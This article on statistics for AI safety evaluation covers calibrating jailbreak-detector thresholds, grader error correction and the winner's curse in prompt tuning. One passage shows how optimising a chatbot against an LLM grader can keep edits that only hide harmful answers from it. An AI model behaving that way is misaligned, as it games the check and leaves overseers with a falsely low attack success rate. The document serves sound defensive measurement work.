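Conformal calibration sets the threshold at the second-highest of the 200 calibration scores, so it flags one calibration prompt, where the simpler rule flagged two. If a new harmless prompt is exchangeable with the calibration prompts, meaning that every ordering of the 201 prompts is equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any of the 201 ranks. The probability that it scores above the threshold is therefore 2/201, or just under 1%.

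This guarantee is an average over many possible calibration splits. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the tail determines how often a team draws a bad calibration sample. When the threshold is the second-highest of 200 scores, the true false-positive rate exceeds 1% for about 40% of calibration samples. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance as $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$ for a target error rate $\alpha$, so the standard deviation here is 0.7 percentage points.

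Exchangeability fails if the calibration prompts and the new prompts come from different sources. It also fails if the calibration prompts were used in choosing the filter, because the filter was then selected for its behaviour on those prompts alone.

Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024) measured this second failure in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*. When an analyst calibrates many models on the same data and keeps the one with the narrowest prediction ranges, the winner's curse tends to make that model's ranges too narrow for new data.

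Liang and colleagues ran a test on protein-structure data with 400 candidate models, 500 calibration points and a target coverage of 90%. When they used the same points to choose the model and set its ranges, the ranges contained the outcome 88.1% of the time. When they used separate points for the two tasks, coverage was 90.2%, but the ranges were about 6% wider. They call the loss of coverage from reusing points quite mild here, but in simulations with only 100 calibration points it became large as the number of models grew.

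They also quote a theoretical limit on the loss. This limit is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln(k)/n}$ for $k$ models and $n$ points, as is the error in the best of a fixed list of scores. For 400 models and 500 points, the limit guarantees only about 80%, so the measured loss was much smaller than the worst case.

The effect could be larger for filters with a strict threshold. Suppose a team compares 20 filters of equal quality, each with the two bell curves described earlier, and their scores are independent. The team sets each filter's threshold at its third-highest score on the same 200 harmless inputs, then keeps the filter with the highest detection rate on a large set of attacks. That filter will have the lowest threshold, so it will also have the highest actual false-positive rate, typically about 3.4%. The team would report roughly 88% detection at 1% false positives, although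 each of the 20 filters detects only 75% at an actual rate of 1%. Real filters would share some errors, which reduces the effect.

### Thresholds from curated prompts, tested on real users

All these calculations assume that harmless prompts in use resemble the calibration prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested what happens when they do not. They studied four jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal signals:

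- MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 harmless and harmful reference prompts.
- GradSafe compares gradients, which measure how the model's parameters would change in response to a prompt.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
- The linear probe, the same kind of detector that Fomin tested, is trained on the activations of MTK's reference prompts.

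They added a baseline, windowed perplexity, which measures only how improbable the text is. They tested all five on Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna chat models, using twelve families of jailbreaks.

They first set each threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to allow a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Then they applied the thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. Finally, they recalibrated the thresholds on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts and measured detection again.

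| Detector | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold (range over four models) | The same, Llama-2 only | Detection on Llama-2, Dolly threshold | Detection on Llama-2, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
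| Windowed perplexity | 12.2% to 17.4% | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

The detection rates are averages over the twelve families. MTK did detect 96.5% of those attacks, but it also flagged almost a quarter of harmless ToxicChat prompts. After recalibration cut its false positive rate to 5.4%, MTK missed more than two in five attacks.

Chance does not explain most of the excess. With 200 calibration prompts, the true rate can differ from 5%, and measuring it on 500 fresh prompts adds sampling noise. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, gives the exact distribution of such a count, and *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives it by combining a Beta distribution with a binomial one. In this distribution, with these sample sizes, 95% of results fall below about 9%, the bound Tehabsim and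 colleagues also use. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded that bound.

When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples of the same size as the Dolly set, its false-positive rate was still lower than with the Dolly threshold. The small size of the calibration set therefore doesn't explain the difference either.

### A different population or leakage?

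The failure on ToxicChat comes mainly from distribution shift. Tehabsim and colleagues kept the calibration and evaluation prompts separate and removed duplicates. MTK's false-positive rate on Llama-2 stayed close to 5% on held-out Dolly prompts, so its threshold was valid for prompts from that source. By contrast, a threshold fitted on the evaluation data can look perfect on those prompts and be wrong even for new prompts from the same source. Fitting it on more prompts from that source, kept separate from the evaluation data, would correct this problem, but more Dolly prompts would not make a threshold suitable for ToxicChat.

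MTK and the linear probe both use Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which may have widened the gap for these two detectors. Tehabsim and colleagues excluded those prompts from calibration, but the other Dolly prompts they calibrated on resemble them and received lower scores than real users' prompts did, which lowered the threshold. GradSafe and windowed perplexity have no such connection with Dolly and still exceeded the 5% budget on ToxicChat with all four models, so a change of population is enough to cause the failure.

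Chen and colleagues found the same weakness. With one of their two detectors, a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe text flagged between 12% and 92% of text from two harmless sources that were absent from training, depending on the model. Adjusting the detector with labelled samples of 1% of the unsafe text and 1% of the new harmless text reduced the share of new harmless text flagged to at most 4.1%. But the test text came from the same two sources as the harmless samples, so the experiment does not show how often the adjusted detector would flag harmless text from other new sources.

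Recalibration on real users' prompts also showed how sensitive a detection rate can be to its threshold. One attack family, SAA, adds an optimised suffix to a jailbreak template. On Llama-2, MTK detected 11.4% of 500 SAA prompts at a measured false-positive rate of 5.4%, but all of them at 7.6%. The usual interval around 11.4% is about 9% to 14%, which doesn't account for the choice of threshold, even though a slightly lower one would have caught every prompt. The released SAA prompts share one underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes, which may be why their scores are so close together. MTK also caught only 11.2% of SAA prompts built from 850 different requests, so the low detection rate is not confined to that one request.

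At a stricter limit of 1% false positives, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although average AUC was as high as 0.962. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody could use in practice.

A detector's reference prompts also affect its results. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with SAA-like prompts that were not in the test, and recalibrated the threshold. With Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. They also found that the random seeds published with MTK gave the best average AUC of 50 runs for three of the models and the second-best for the fourth. They do not suggest a reason, but this is unlikely to be luck. Picking a seed by its score would be selection among versions.

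These results cover known attacks by people who are not trying to evade the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues adapted some of the detectors to models they were not designed for, and ask readers not to treat the comparison as a ranking. ToxicChat and WildChat are only stand-ins for any particular product's traffic.

### Correcting for a grader's errors

An attack success rate depends on which answers the grader, usually another language model, labels harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues left model-graded harm out of their main results after checking 40 answers that the HarmBench grader had labelled harmful and finding that only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

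Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that standard error bars, including Miller's, assume a grader that is always right. They correct the score with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. Let $\theta$ be the true attack success rate. The grader's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. The judged rate $p$ then combines correct and false accusations:

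$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same correction for a failure rate. The correction subtracts the grader's false-positive rate from the judged rate, then divides the result by the grader's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate.

Suppose a grader labels 9% of the chatbot's answers harmful. Its true sensitivity is 70% and its specificity is 97%, so the true attack success rate is $0.06/0.67$, or 9.0%. If the team believes the sensitivity is 90%, it calculates $0.06/0.87$, or 6.9%.

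| Believed sensitivity | Believed specificity | Corrected attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (true) | 97% (true) | 9.0% |
| 90% | 97% | 6.9% |
| 70% | 99% | 11.6% |
| 90% | 99% | 9.0% |

The uncorrected 9% was right by coincidence, because the harmful answers the grader missed balanced the harmless ones it flagged. Lee and colleagues show that this happens when the true rate is $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$, which is 9.1% for this grader. The judged rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. Correcting with an inflated sensitivity lowers the accurate figure, which makes the chatbot look safer than it is. Overestimating specificity raises the estimate, and in the last row the two mistakes happen to cancel.

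### The interval for a graded score

The grader's error rates are estimates too, made from a limited number of answers that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues add this uncertainty to the interval. With $n$ graded answers, and $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless answers labelled by people, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

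With 400 graded answers and 100 human labels each for harmful and harmless answers, the 95% interval around 9.0% is about 6.3 points in each direction. The usual formula gives 2.8 points. Most of the uncertainty from the grader comes from its specificity, because nearly all the answers are harmless and the grader could wrongly flag any of them. Lee and colleagues therefore propose dividing the labelling effort unequally after a small pilot. Here, the best division of 200 labels is about 160 harmless answers and 40 harmful ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, which makes the correction's denominator small.

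*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a grader that classified pairs of comments from reviews of the same paper as similar or dissimilar. On 164 pairs labelled in advance, the grader, GPT-5.4, correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study computed intervals by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and drawing new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Drawing new values accounts for uncertainty in those two rates, and resampling whole papers accounts for pairs from the same paper being related.

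Even with 94 labelled pairs, three errors are compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If the safety team knew its grader's specificity no more precisely than this, a judged attack success rate of 9% would be compatible with a true rate of zero.

### Tuning the grader on the labels that measure it

The correction relies on unbiased estimates of the grader's error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the interval by assuming that the graded answers and the labelled answers are independent samples and that the grader is fixed. A team that wants a better grader will probably try several wordings of the grader's instructions and keep the one whose verdicts agree best with the human labels. If the team then estimates the error rates from the same labels, those labels serve as both tuning and calibration data.

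Choosing a grader's instructions on the same labels used to measure its sensitivity can easily make a sensitivity of 70% look like 90%, because harmful answers are scarce. If people label 200 randomly chosen chatbot answers and 9% are harmful, only 18 labels are available to measure sensitivity. Suppose a team tries 20 wordings of the instructions, each with a true sensitivity of 70% and independent errors, and keeps the one that catches the most of those 18 answers. Its measured sensitivity averages about 89%. Different wordings would share many errors, which reduces the bias, but reading the missed answers and rewriting the instructions to catch them could increase it again.

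The interval from Lee and colleagues' formula does not allow for this. With 400 graded answers and 200 labels, an apparent sensitivity of 90% reduces the interval's coverage only to about 87%, because the interval is so wide. With ten times as many of both and the same error in sensitivity, coverage is about 25%. Scoring the final wording once on fresh human labels removes the bias.

A grader's error rates can also change when the system it grades changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains that a team can reuse one calibration for several models only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on all of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* likewise states that its correction assumes constant error rates across all 65,704 pairs. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased when the graded and labelled answers come from different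 distributions, whereas estimates from some rival methods become biased. But if the shift changes the grader's sensitivity or specificity, their formula will use the wrong values.

Tuning a chatbot against a grader could cause that kind of change. An optimiser that keeps any edit that lowers the judged rate will keep edits that prevent harmful answers, but also edits that only make harmful answers harder for the grader to detect. If sensitivity drops from 70% to 50% during tuning while the true attack success rate stays at 9.0%, the judged rate falls from 9.0% to 7.2%. Correcting with the old sensitivity then gives 6.3%, so the attack success rate appears to have fallen by almost a third when it has not changed. To spot this error, people would have to label a sample of the tuned chatbot's answers, including some that the grader marked as harmless.

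## Valid intervals when the same data must serve twice

Safety teams often have too few prompts to keep some untouched for the final test. For example, it takes an expert to write a prompt that tests whether a model gives real help with a pathogen, and to judge the answer. Dherin and colleagues had to generate extra requests before they could make three splits.

Suppose the safety team has only the 400 prompts and must use them both to choose among its 20 system prompts and to report a score for the chosen one. Several statistical methods can still give a valid interval, but they differ in their assumptions, the quantity the interval describes, and their drawbacks. Most of these methods correct the interval after tuning, whereas Thresholdout limits what the team learns during tuning.

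### Intervals for all versions at once

The Bonferroni correction makes all 20 intervals wide enough to be right together:

1. List every version that the team might have chosen.
2. Divide the allowed error rate of 5% by the number of versions, which gives 0.25% each.
3. Compute a 99.75% interval for every version, and report the winner's.

The probability that at least one of the 20 intervals misses its true value is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, 20 × 0.25% = 5%. When all 20 contain their true values, so does the interval for the version the team picked, whatever rule they used to pick it. The bound holds however strongly the versions' errors are correlated.

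The valid interval is 54% wider, because the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 to 3.02. In the 20-version case, where the true rate is 10% and the winning score averages 7.2%, the interval runs from about 3.3% to 11.1% and contains the true rate. The interval is still centred on 7.2%, so a reader who looks only at the score sees the same overly favourable number as before.

The bell curve is less accurate this far into its tails, and a score that is too low also makes the standard error too small. With the simple formula, the corrected interval covers the true rate in only about 90% of studies in this example. Exact binomial intervals cover it in at least 95%. For 29 successes in 400, the exact interval runs from about 3.9% to 12.0%.

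The multiplier grows slowly with the number of versions, reaching 3.48 for 100 and 4.06 for 1,000. It is larger than necessary when the versions share most of their errors. If the team knows that every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.8, a multiplier of about 2.65 is enough for 20 versions.

In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) show on real data how much wider a valid interval can be. They ran eight small language models on four benchmarks and estimated how much a perfect router, a program that sends each question to a model that answers it correctly, could gain over the best single model. On 300 science questions the gain was 9.7 points. The usual 95% interval was 6.6 to 13.6 points, but it ignores that the same questions were used to pick the best model. Exact intervals with a Bonferroni correction gave 1.6 to 18.1 points, more than twice the width.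 Part of the extra width comes from subtracting the limits of separate intervals, which ignores that they are all based on the same questions.

The correction can also leave a claim without support. Shihab and colleagues tested a family of 11 routing policies, eight of which each used a single model throughout. The simultaneous interval for the best policy's gain over the best single model had a lower bound of zero on all four benchmarks, although the best routers in the study had measured gains of 1.4 to 2.6 points.

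### Compared with holding out half

The team could instead choose the version on 200 prompts and score it on the other 200. The score is then unbiased, but the interval is 41% wider than one from 400 prompts because the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. For equally good versions with a true rate of 10%, the interval runs on average from about 5.8% to 14.2%.

One drawback of using fewer prompts to choose a version is that the team picks the best one less often. In the example where one version has a true attack success rate of 6% and nineteen have 10%, the team picks the best version about four times in five with 400 prompts, but only about half the time with 200. The average true rate of the version it deploys therefore rises from 6.7% to 7.9%.

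The comparison changes when a safety claim needs only an upper bound. With a known standard error of 1.5 points and 20 equally good versions, the Bonferroni upper bound averages 11.4% and the bound from a held-out half averages 13.5%. The Bonferroni bound is lower because the winning version's measured rate is low partly by luck, and the bound's larger margin is just big enough to allow for that luck. If one version is far ahead of the rest, luck plays little part in the choice. Holding out half is then better, because its bound lies about 3.5 points above the true rate on average, compared with about 4.2 points for the Bonferroni bound.

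Neither method protects against versions that the team tried but did not count. If the team tested 100 equally good versions with independent errors but corrected for only 20, the coverage of the Bonferroni interval falls to 88%. With 1,000 versions, it falls to 29%. A held-out half remains valid however many versions the team tried on the other half. But if the team once tested a draft on the held-out half and dropped it because of the result, that half has influenced the choice. An outsider who does not know the number of versions can use Yang and Chen's sensitivity curve to see how many the team could have tried with the claim still holding.

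The Bonferroni guarantee also holds only on average over all possible winners. In a simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, one candidate was better than the rest by four standard errors. Nominal 90% Bonferroni intervals contained the winner's true value 98.3% of the time, but only 81.1% of the time when the wrong candidate won.

### Conditioning on the win

Conditional inference aims for 95% coverage for each version among the studies in which that version wins. Suppose that version 7 has the lowest score, 7.2%, and the runner-up has 7.9%. In every study where version 7 beats a runner-up at 7.9%, its score is below 7.9%, so its scores across those studies follow a bell curve cut off at 7.9%. The method compares the observed 7.2% with this cut-off curve.

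Write $y$ for the winning score, $l$ for the runner-up's and $\sigma$ for the standard error. If the versions' errors are independent, the 95% interval contains every true rate $\mu$ for which

$$0.025 \;\le\; \frac{\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{l-\mu}{\sigma}\right)} \;\le\; 0.975$$

The numerator is the ordinary probability of a score as low as the winner's. Dividing it by the probability of scoring below the runner-up restricts the calculation to studies in which this version won.

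The width of the valid interval depends heavily on the winner's lead. In the next table, the winning score is 7.2% and the standard error is a constant 1.5 points, which give a usual interval of 4.3% to 10.1%.

| Lead over the runner-up | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4.5 points | 4.3% to 10.3% |
| 1.5 points | 4.3% to 13.1% |
| 0.7 points | 4.5% to 19% |
| 0.25 points (one prompt in 400) | 5.2% to about 40% |

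When one version clearly wins, the correction barely widens the interval. In a near tie, the upper limit becomes useless, because a much worse version that happened to win would also have scored just below the runner-up, so the winner's score hardly rules out a high true rate. The last row shows only the scale of the problem, since the standard error would not stay at 1.5 points for a rate of 40%. When 20 versions are equally good, the winner leads by 0.7 points on average, so the method works worst in the cases where the winner's curse is greatest.

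Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that intervals of this kind are infinitely wide on average. An attack success rate cannot exceed 100%, so its interval cannot be infinitely wide, but one that reaches 40% is still little use to a safety team. Neufeld and colleagues add that the analyst must be able to state the selection rule formally, so the method cannot be used for a version that someone picked after looking through the results without keeping a record.

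A held-out half gives the same conditional guarantee, since its prompts are independent of the choice, and its intervals can't become extremely wide. But splitting wastes the information left in the first half after the choice. Data carving recovers this information by choosing on one half and then using all the prompts for the interval, conditional on the choice. It is strictly more powerful than splitting, but according to Neufeld and colleagues, there is little ready-made software for it. They also describe data thinning, in which an analyst adds random noise to a normally distributed score to make two independent, noisier scores. This could help an outsider who has only the 20 published scores and can't split the prompts.

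*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) deals with near ties by making the choice slightly random. The analyst picks each candidate with a probability that rises exponentially with its score, so the highest-scoring candidate usually wins but a close rival sometimes does. The analyst therefore knows the exact chance of each choice for any set of scores, and uses that chance in the calculation in place of the sharp cut-off.

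In an example with normally distributed data, the older conditional intervals were almost six times as long as the new ones. Holding out half the data gave intervals closer in length to the new ones, but led to clearly worse choices of candidate. Randomizing the selection also lowers quality slightly, though the analyst can cap the average loss in advance. A safety team may still find it awkward to explain why it deployed a version that did not score best.

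### Nested cross-validation and cross-fitting

Bonferroni and conditional inference both require a fixed list of versions, which doesn't exist when an automated optimiser builds each version from earlier results. Even if the optimiser's only feedback was whether each of 20 edits had helped, it could have ended at any of about a million versions. Correcting for all of them would mean multiplying the standard error by about 5.5.

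Nested cross-validation avoids the counting by rerunning the whole search:

1. Divide the 400 prompts into five folds of 80, with all rewordings of one request in the same fold.
2. Set one fold aside and run the complete tuning procedure on the other 320 prompts, including any further splits that it needs to compare versions. This is the inner loop.
3. Score the resulting system once on the 80 prompts set aside. This is the outer loop.
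4. Repeat for every fold and average the five scores.

Each prompt is used to score exactly one system, which was tuned without that prompt. The average score estimates how well the tuning procedure does with 320 prompts, not how well any particular chatbot does. If the team then tunes on all 400 prompts and deploys the result, it is deploying a sixth system that nobody has tested. That system will usually be about as good as the other five, but the team could not detect an unlucky final run from this calculation.

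Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in Error Estimation When Using Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, simulated datasets in which two classes did not differ, so no classifier could do better than chance. They tuned classifiers by ordinary cross-validation and used the lowest error as their estimate of performance. For support vector machines, a common type of classifier, this estimate was below 30% in 38% of the datasets. Nested cross-validation, which tunes in an inner loop and estimates error in an outer loop, gave estimates very close to the error on independent test data.

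An interval around the nested estimate is harder to get. The five scores are not independent, because any two of the five tuning sets share 240 of their 320 prompts, and each prompt that scores one system helps to build the other four. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for every distribution of the data. *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) finds that the usual intervals can have coverage far below the stated level, and proposes another nested scheme to estimate the variance better.

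The method also requires a search that can restart from scratch. A program can do this with five times the compute, but a researcher who read the failures in the first run will remember them in the second. For tuning by hand, the only one of these options that works is holding out half the data and letting nobody read it.

Cross-fitting applies the same rotation to a smaller part of the system. A team can set a detector's threshold on the harmless prompts in four folds, apply it to those in the fifth, and rotate, so that it never tests a threshold on prompts used to set it. Shihab and colleagues did this with five folds for their routers. Refitting a threshold takes seconds, so the reruns add little time. The pooled false-positive rate is then a valid estimate, but it describes thresholds set on four fifths of the data.

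### SIREN

SIREN, the procedure that Zhang and colleagues designed for automatic prompt tuning, avoids rerunning the search. It starts when the search has ended, and it uses a pool of evaluation items that the tuner has never seen:

1. Freeze the shortlist of versions that the search kept.
2. Divide the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Compute each version's score $s_k$ on the scoring half, and give it a weight proportional to $e^{s_k/\tau}$.
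4. Average the versions' scores on the held-out half, using these weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random halves, ten times in the main experiments, and average the results.

The weighting is called softmax, and $\tau$ is its temperature. (This is separate from the temperature setting that controls how random a language model's answers are.) A small $\tau$ puts nearly all the weight on the best-scoring version, and a large $\tau$ spreads it evenly. The result is the expected score of a version picked at random with these probabilities and deployed.

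Repeating the split lets us use every item for both tuning and evaluation, but never for both in the same split. In simulations with 500 items and 10 versions, going from one split to five shortened the interval by 22%, about as much as collecting two thirds more items would. Going from five splits to ten shortened it by only another 4%.

SIREN computes the interval with a multiplier bootstrap. Each item affects the estimate directly when it is in a held-out half, and indirectly when it is in a scoring half and shifts the weights. SIREN adds these two effects for each item, multiplies the total by a random number from a bell curve, and records how far the estimate moves. The spread over 2,000 draws gives the interval, without any new model runs. The weights must be smooth because a hard choice of the winner jumps from one version to another, which the bootstrap cannot account for. In simulated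 near ties, intervals for a hard choice covered their target as little as 89.8% of the time. With softmax weights at a temperature of 0.1, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

SIREN's interval was also reliable when the winner's curse was strong. With 50 equally good versions and 500 items, it contained the true value 94.4% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the usual interval around the winning score. In another test, two systems were equally good, but one had a shortlist of 50 versions and the other had a shortlist of 3. The system with the longer shortlist had the higher winning score 94% of the time.

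### The MMLU-Pro experiment

Zhang and colleagues then tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. They used two tuners, a random search and the optimiser DSPy, with four budgets each, which gives 176 combinations of model, subject, tuner and budget. Tuning used 100 questions per subject. The evaluation pool had 1,251 mathematics questions and 1,101 law questions, and each shortlist had ten prompt versions from random search or six from DSPy.

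| Subject and tuner | Winning score minus the reference | SIREN minus the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 points | −0.01 points |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 points | −0.05 points |
| Law, random search | +1.90 points | +0.08 points |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 points | −0.20 points |

The 1.0 to 3.1 points that SIREN removed from winning scores may not all be error, because they were measured against the score of SIREN's own rule, averaged over 100,000 random splits of the same answers. Scores lie between 0 and 1 and the experiments used a temperature of 1, so a version that is 5 percentage points better gets only $e^{0.05}$, or 1.05, times the weight. Even a lead of 20 points gives only 1.22 times the weight. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and the best version should score above that average.

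This effect can be large, as it was for Llama 3.1 on the mathematics questions. With the smallest random search, the winning score was 20.3% and the reference 14.5%. With 1,251 questions, the standard error is about 1.1 points, and the top score among ten equally good versions would be only about 1.7 points too high even if their errors were independent. Most of the 5.8-point gap must therefore come from real differences between the versions.

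In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues compare the methods more fairly by measuring each against its own target. For a winning score, the target is the true score of the winning version. Over the 176 combinations, winning scores were then 0.22 points too high on average, compared with 1.85 points against the common reference. SIREN was 0.05 points too low. Both methods correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases. Most of the gap in the main results therefore comes from the difference in targets, and only a small part is bias.

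Even the 0.22 points may be somewhat too low. The appendix simulates fresh data by redrawing questions from the answers already collected, which treats the observed differences between versions as real, including any due to luck. If the versions were actually equally good, this calculation would find only about 70% of the bias. The true figure is therefore probably no more than about 0.3 points, which is still small. Pools of more than 1,100 questions, real differences between versions and shared errors would all help keep it small. A safety team with 400 prompts and 20 similar versions has fewer of these advantages.

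### When SIREN fits a safety test

SIREN needs items that the tuner never saw, and the safety team has none. The team could let the optimiser use 100 of its 400 prompts and keep 300 for SIREN, but a smaller pool makes the estimate noisier. In a test with only 64 programming tasks for evaluation, SIREN's estimate differed from its reference by about 1.4 points on average.

An average over the shortlist does not describe the risk of the one system prompt the team will deploy. Lowering the temperature moves the average closer to the winner's attack success rate, but the temperature has to be about 0.01 to give a version with a 7% rate 20 times the weight of one with a 10% rate. On 200 prompts, the standard error of each score is about 2 points, so at that temperature noise would shift the weights almost as much as it shifts a hard choice. The interval would therefore probably lose coverage when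 versions are nearly tied.

The interval is also conditional on the search that was run, so it excludes variation between runs of the tuner. Zhang and colleagues compared SIREN with nested cross-validation on law questions, using 20 complete reruns of the tuner. Nested cross-validation gave 32.4% for the versions the tuner returned, and SIREN's estimates averaged 32.7%. In a separate experiment, the weighted mix from one fixed run scored 0.47 points below the average version returned over repeated runs, with a 95% interval from −2.98 to 1.89. These results are compatible with close agreement but too imprecise to establish it.

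### Choosing a method

| Method | Form of leakage it suits | What the interval describes | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Best of a fixed list, with every version counted | The chosen version, on average over possible winners | 54% wider for 20 versions, and the score stays too favourable |
| Held-out half | Any choice or repeated testing confined to the other half, including thresholds and graders | The chosen version | 41% wider, and a poorer choice |
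| Conditional inference | Best of a fixed list under a rule that can be written down | The version that actually won | Extremely wide in near ties |
| Nested cross-validation | Repeated testing by a program that can start again | The average system that the procedure produces | Several full searches and no fully reliable variance |
| Cross-fitting | Thresholds and other quickly fitted parts | The average result of the fitting rule | The deployed fit itself goes untested |
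| SIREN | Choice from a shortlist after a search on other data | A weighted mix of the shortlist | Needs unseen items, and may describe a system that nobody deploys |

None of these methods corrects a score when the evaluation items also appeared in the data that trained the model or detector. If 80 of the 400 prompts have twins in that data, as in the earlier example, every random half, fold or redraw contains about the same share of twins, so the expected score stays at 8.4% instead of the true 10%. A Bonferroni interval may be wide enough to include 10%, but only by accident. The correction accounts for luck in choosing among versions, and the twins would lower the score even if the team had tested only one.

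## Keeping the splits separate in practice

No statistical correction can repair a score on items the system has already been exposed to, so a team has to prevent that kind of leakage while preparing the data. In the 400-prompt case, the work starts with 1,000 harmful prompts from an attack exercise and ends with a published attack success rate and its confidence interval. Information about the evaluation prompts can leak at almost every step in between.

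### Splitting by group

The team should split the prompts before it fits, filters or rewrites anything. If it scales a detector's scores by their average over all 1,000 prompts, the scaling constant contains information about the evaluation prompts. If it has a model paraphrase all 1,000 and then splits at random, paraphrases of the same prompt end up on both sides. In *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, which describes a personal project to recognise songs in concert recordings, Meiklejohn (2026) gives the rule that a derived file has the same role as the data it came from. For example, a cached average of test items counts as test data, even though it contains no test item.

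The split should keep related items together. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, trained small classifiers to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. They put each question to 16 models, using several attack techniques and settings. The 5,406 questions in their main datasets produced 537,477 answers, or about 99 per question, so a random split of the answers would have put practically every question in both the training and the test data. To prevent this, they kept all answers to a question in the same part.

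However, they matched questions by identical text and collected them from 14 datasets, some of which overlap. If two datasets word the same request differently, it counts as two questions, which can still end up on opposite sides of the split.

Which items belong together depends on what the team wants to claim.

| The score should hold for | Keep on one side |
|---|---|
| New requests | All wordings of a request and all jailbreaks built around it |
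| New jailbreak techniques | All prompts that use one template |
| New attackers | All prompts by one author |
| New sources | All prompts from one dataset or exercise |

Supporting a claim that combines two rows takes more data. Suppose the 1,000 prompts consist of 50 requests, each written into the same 20 templates. To test new requests in new templates, the team could reserve 20 requests and 8 templates for evaluation. That leaves 160 prompts for evaluation and 360 for tuning. The team must discard the other 480, which combine a request from one split with a template from the other. Meiklejohn had the same problem with pairs of performances. No pair was in both splits, but a performance from a training pair could appear in a test pair with a different partner.

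The width of the interval also depends on the groups. If the 400 evaluation prompts are four wordings each of 100 requests, and outcomes for two wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5. The interval around a rate of 10% is then about 4.6 points in each direction instead of 2.9. Jeon and colleagues' final test set has 42,899 answers but only 1,400 source items. At the same correlation, an interval calculated as if the answers were independent would be about a quarter of the correct width.

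### Searching for copies across the split

Grouping works only for relations that somebody recorded, so the team should also compare the texts:

1. Remove differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, and look for exact matches.
2. Give every remaining pair across the split a similarity score.
3. Have someone outside the tuning team read the most similar pairs.

Pairing 600 tuning prompts with 400 evaluation prompts gives 240,000 pairs to score, but a person needs to read perhaps only the top 200. The search should also include any examples in the system prompt, the grader's instructions and a detector's training data.

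In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) combined grouping and searching to build a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors. They assigned every paraphrase and disguised version of an example to the same split as the original. For a test set of medical, legal, financial and programming prompts, they also removed near-duplicates of training items. To find these, they compared the short strings of characters in two prompts, giving more weight to rare strings, and set the cut-off at a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same mix of strings.

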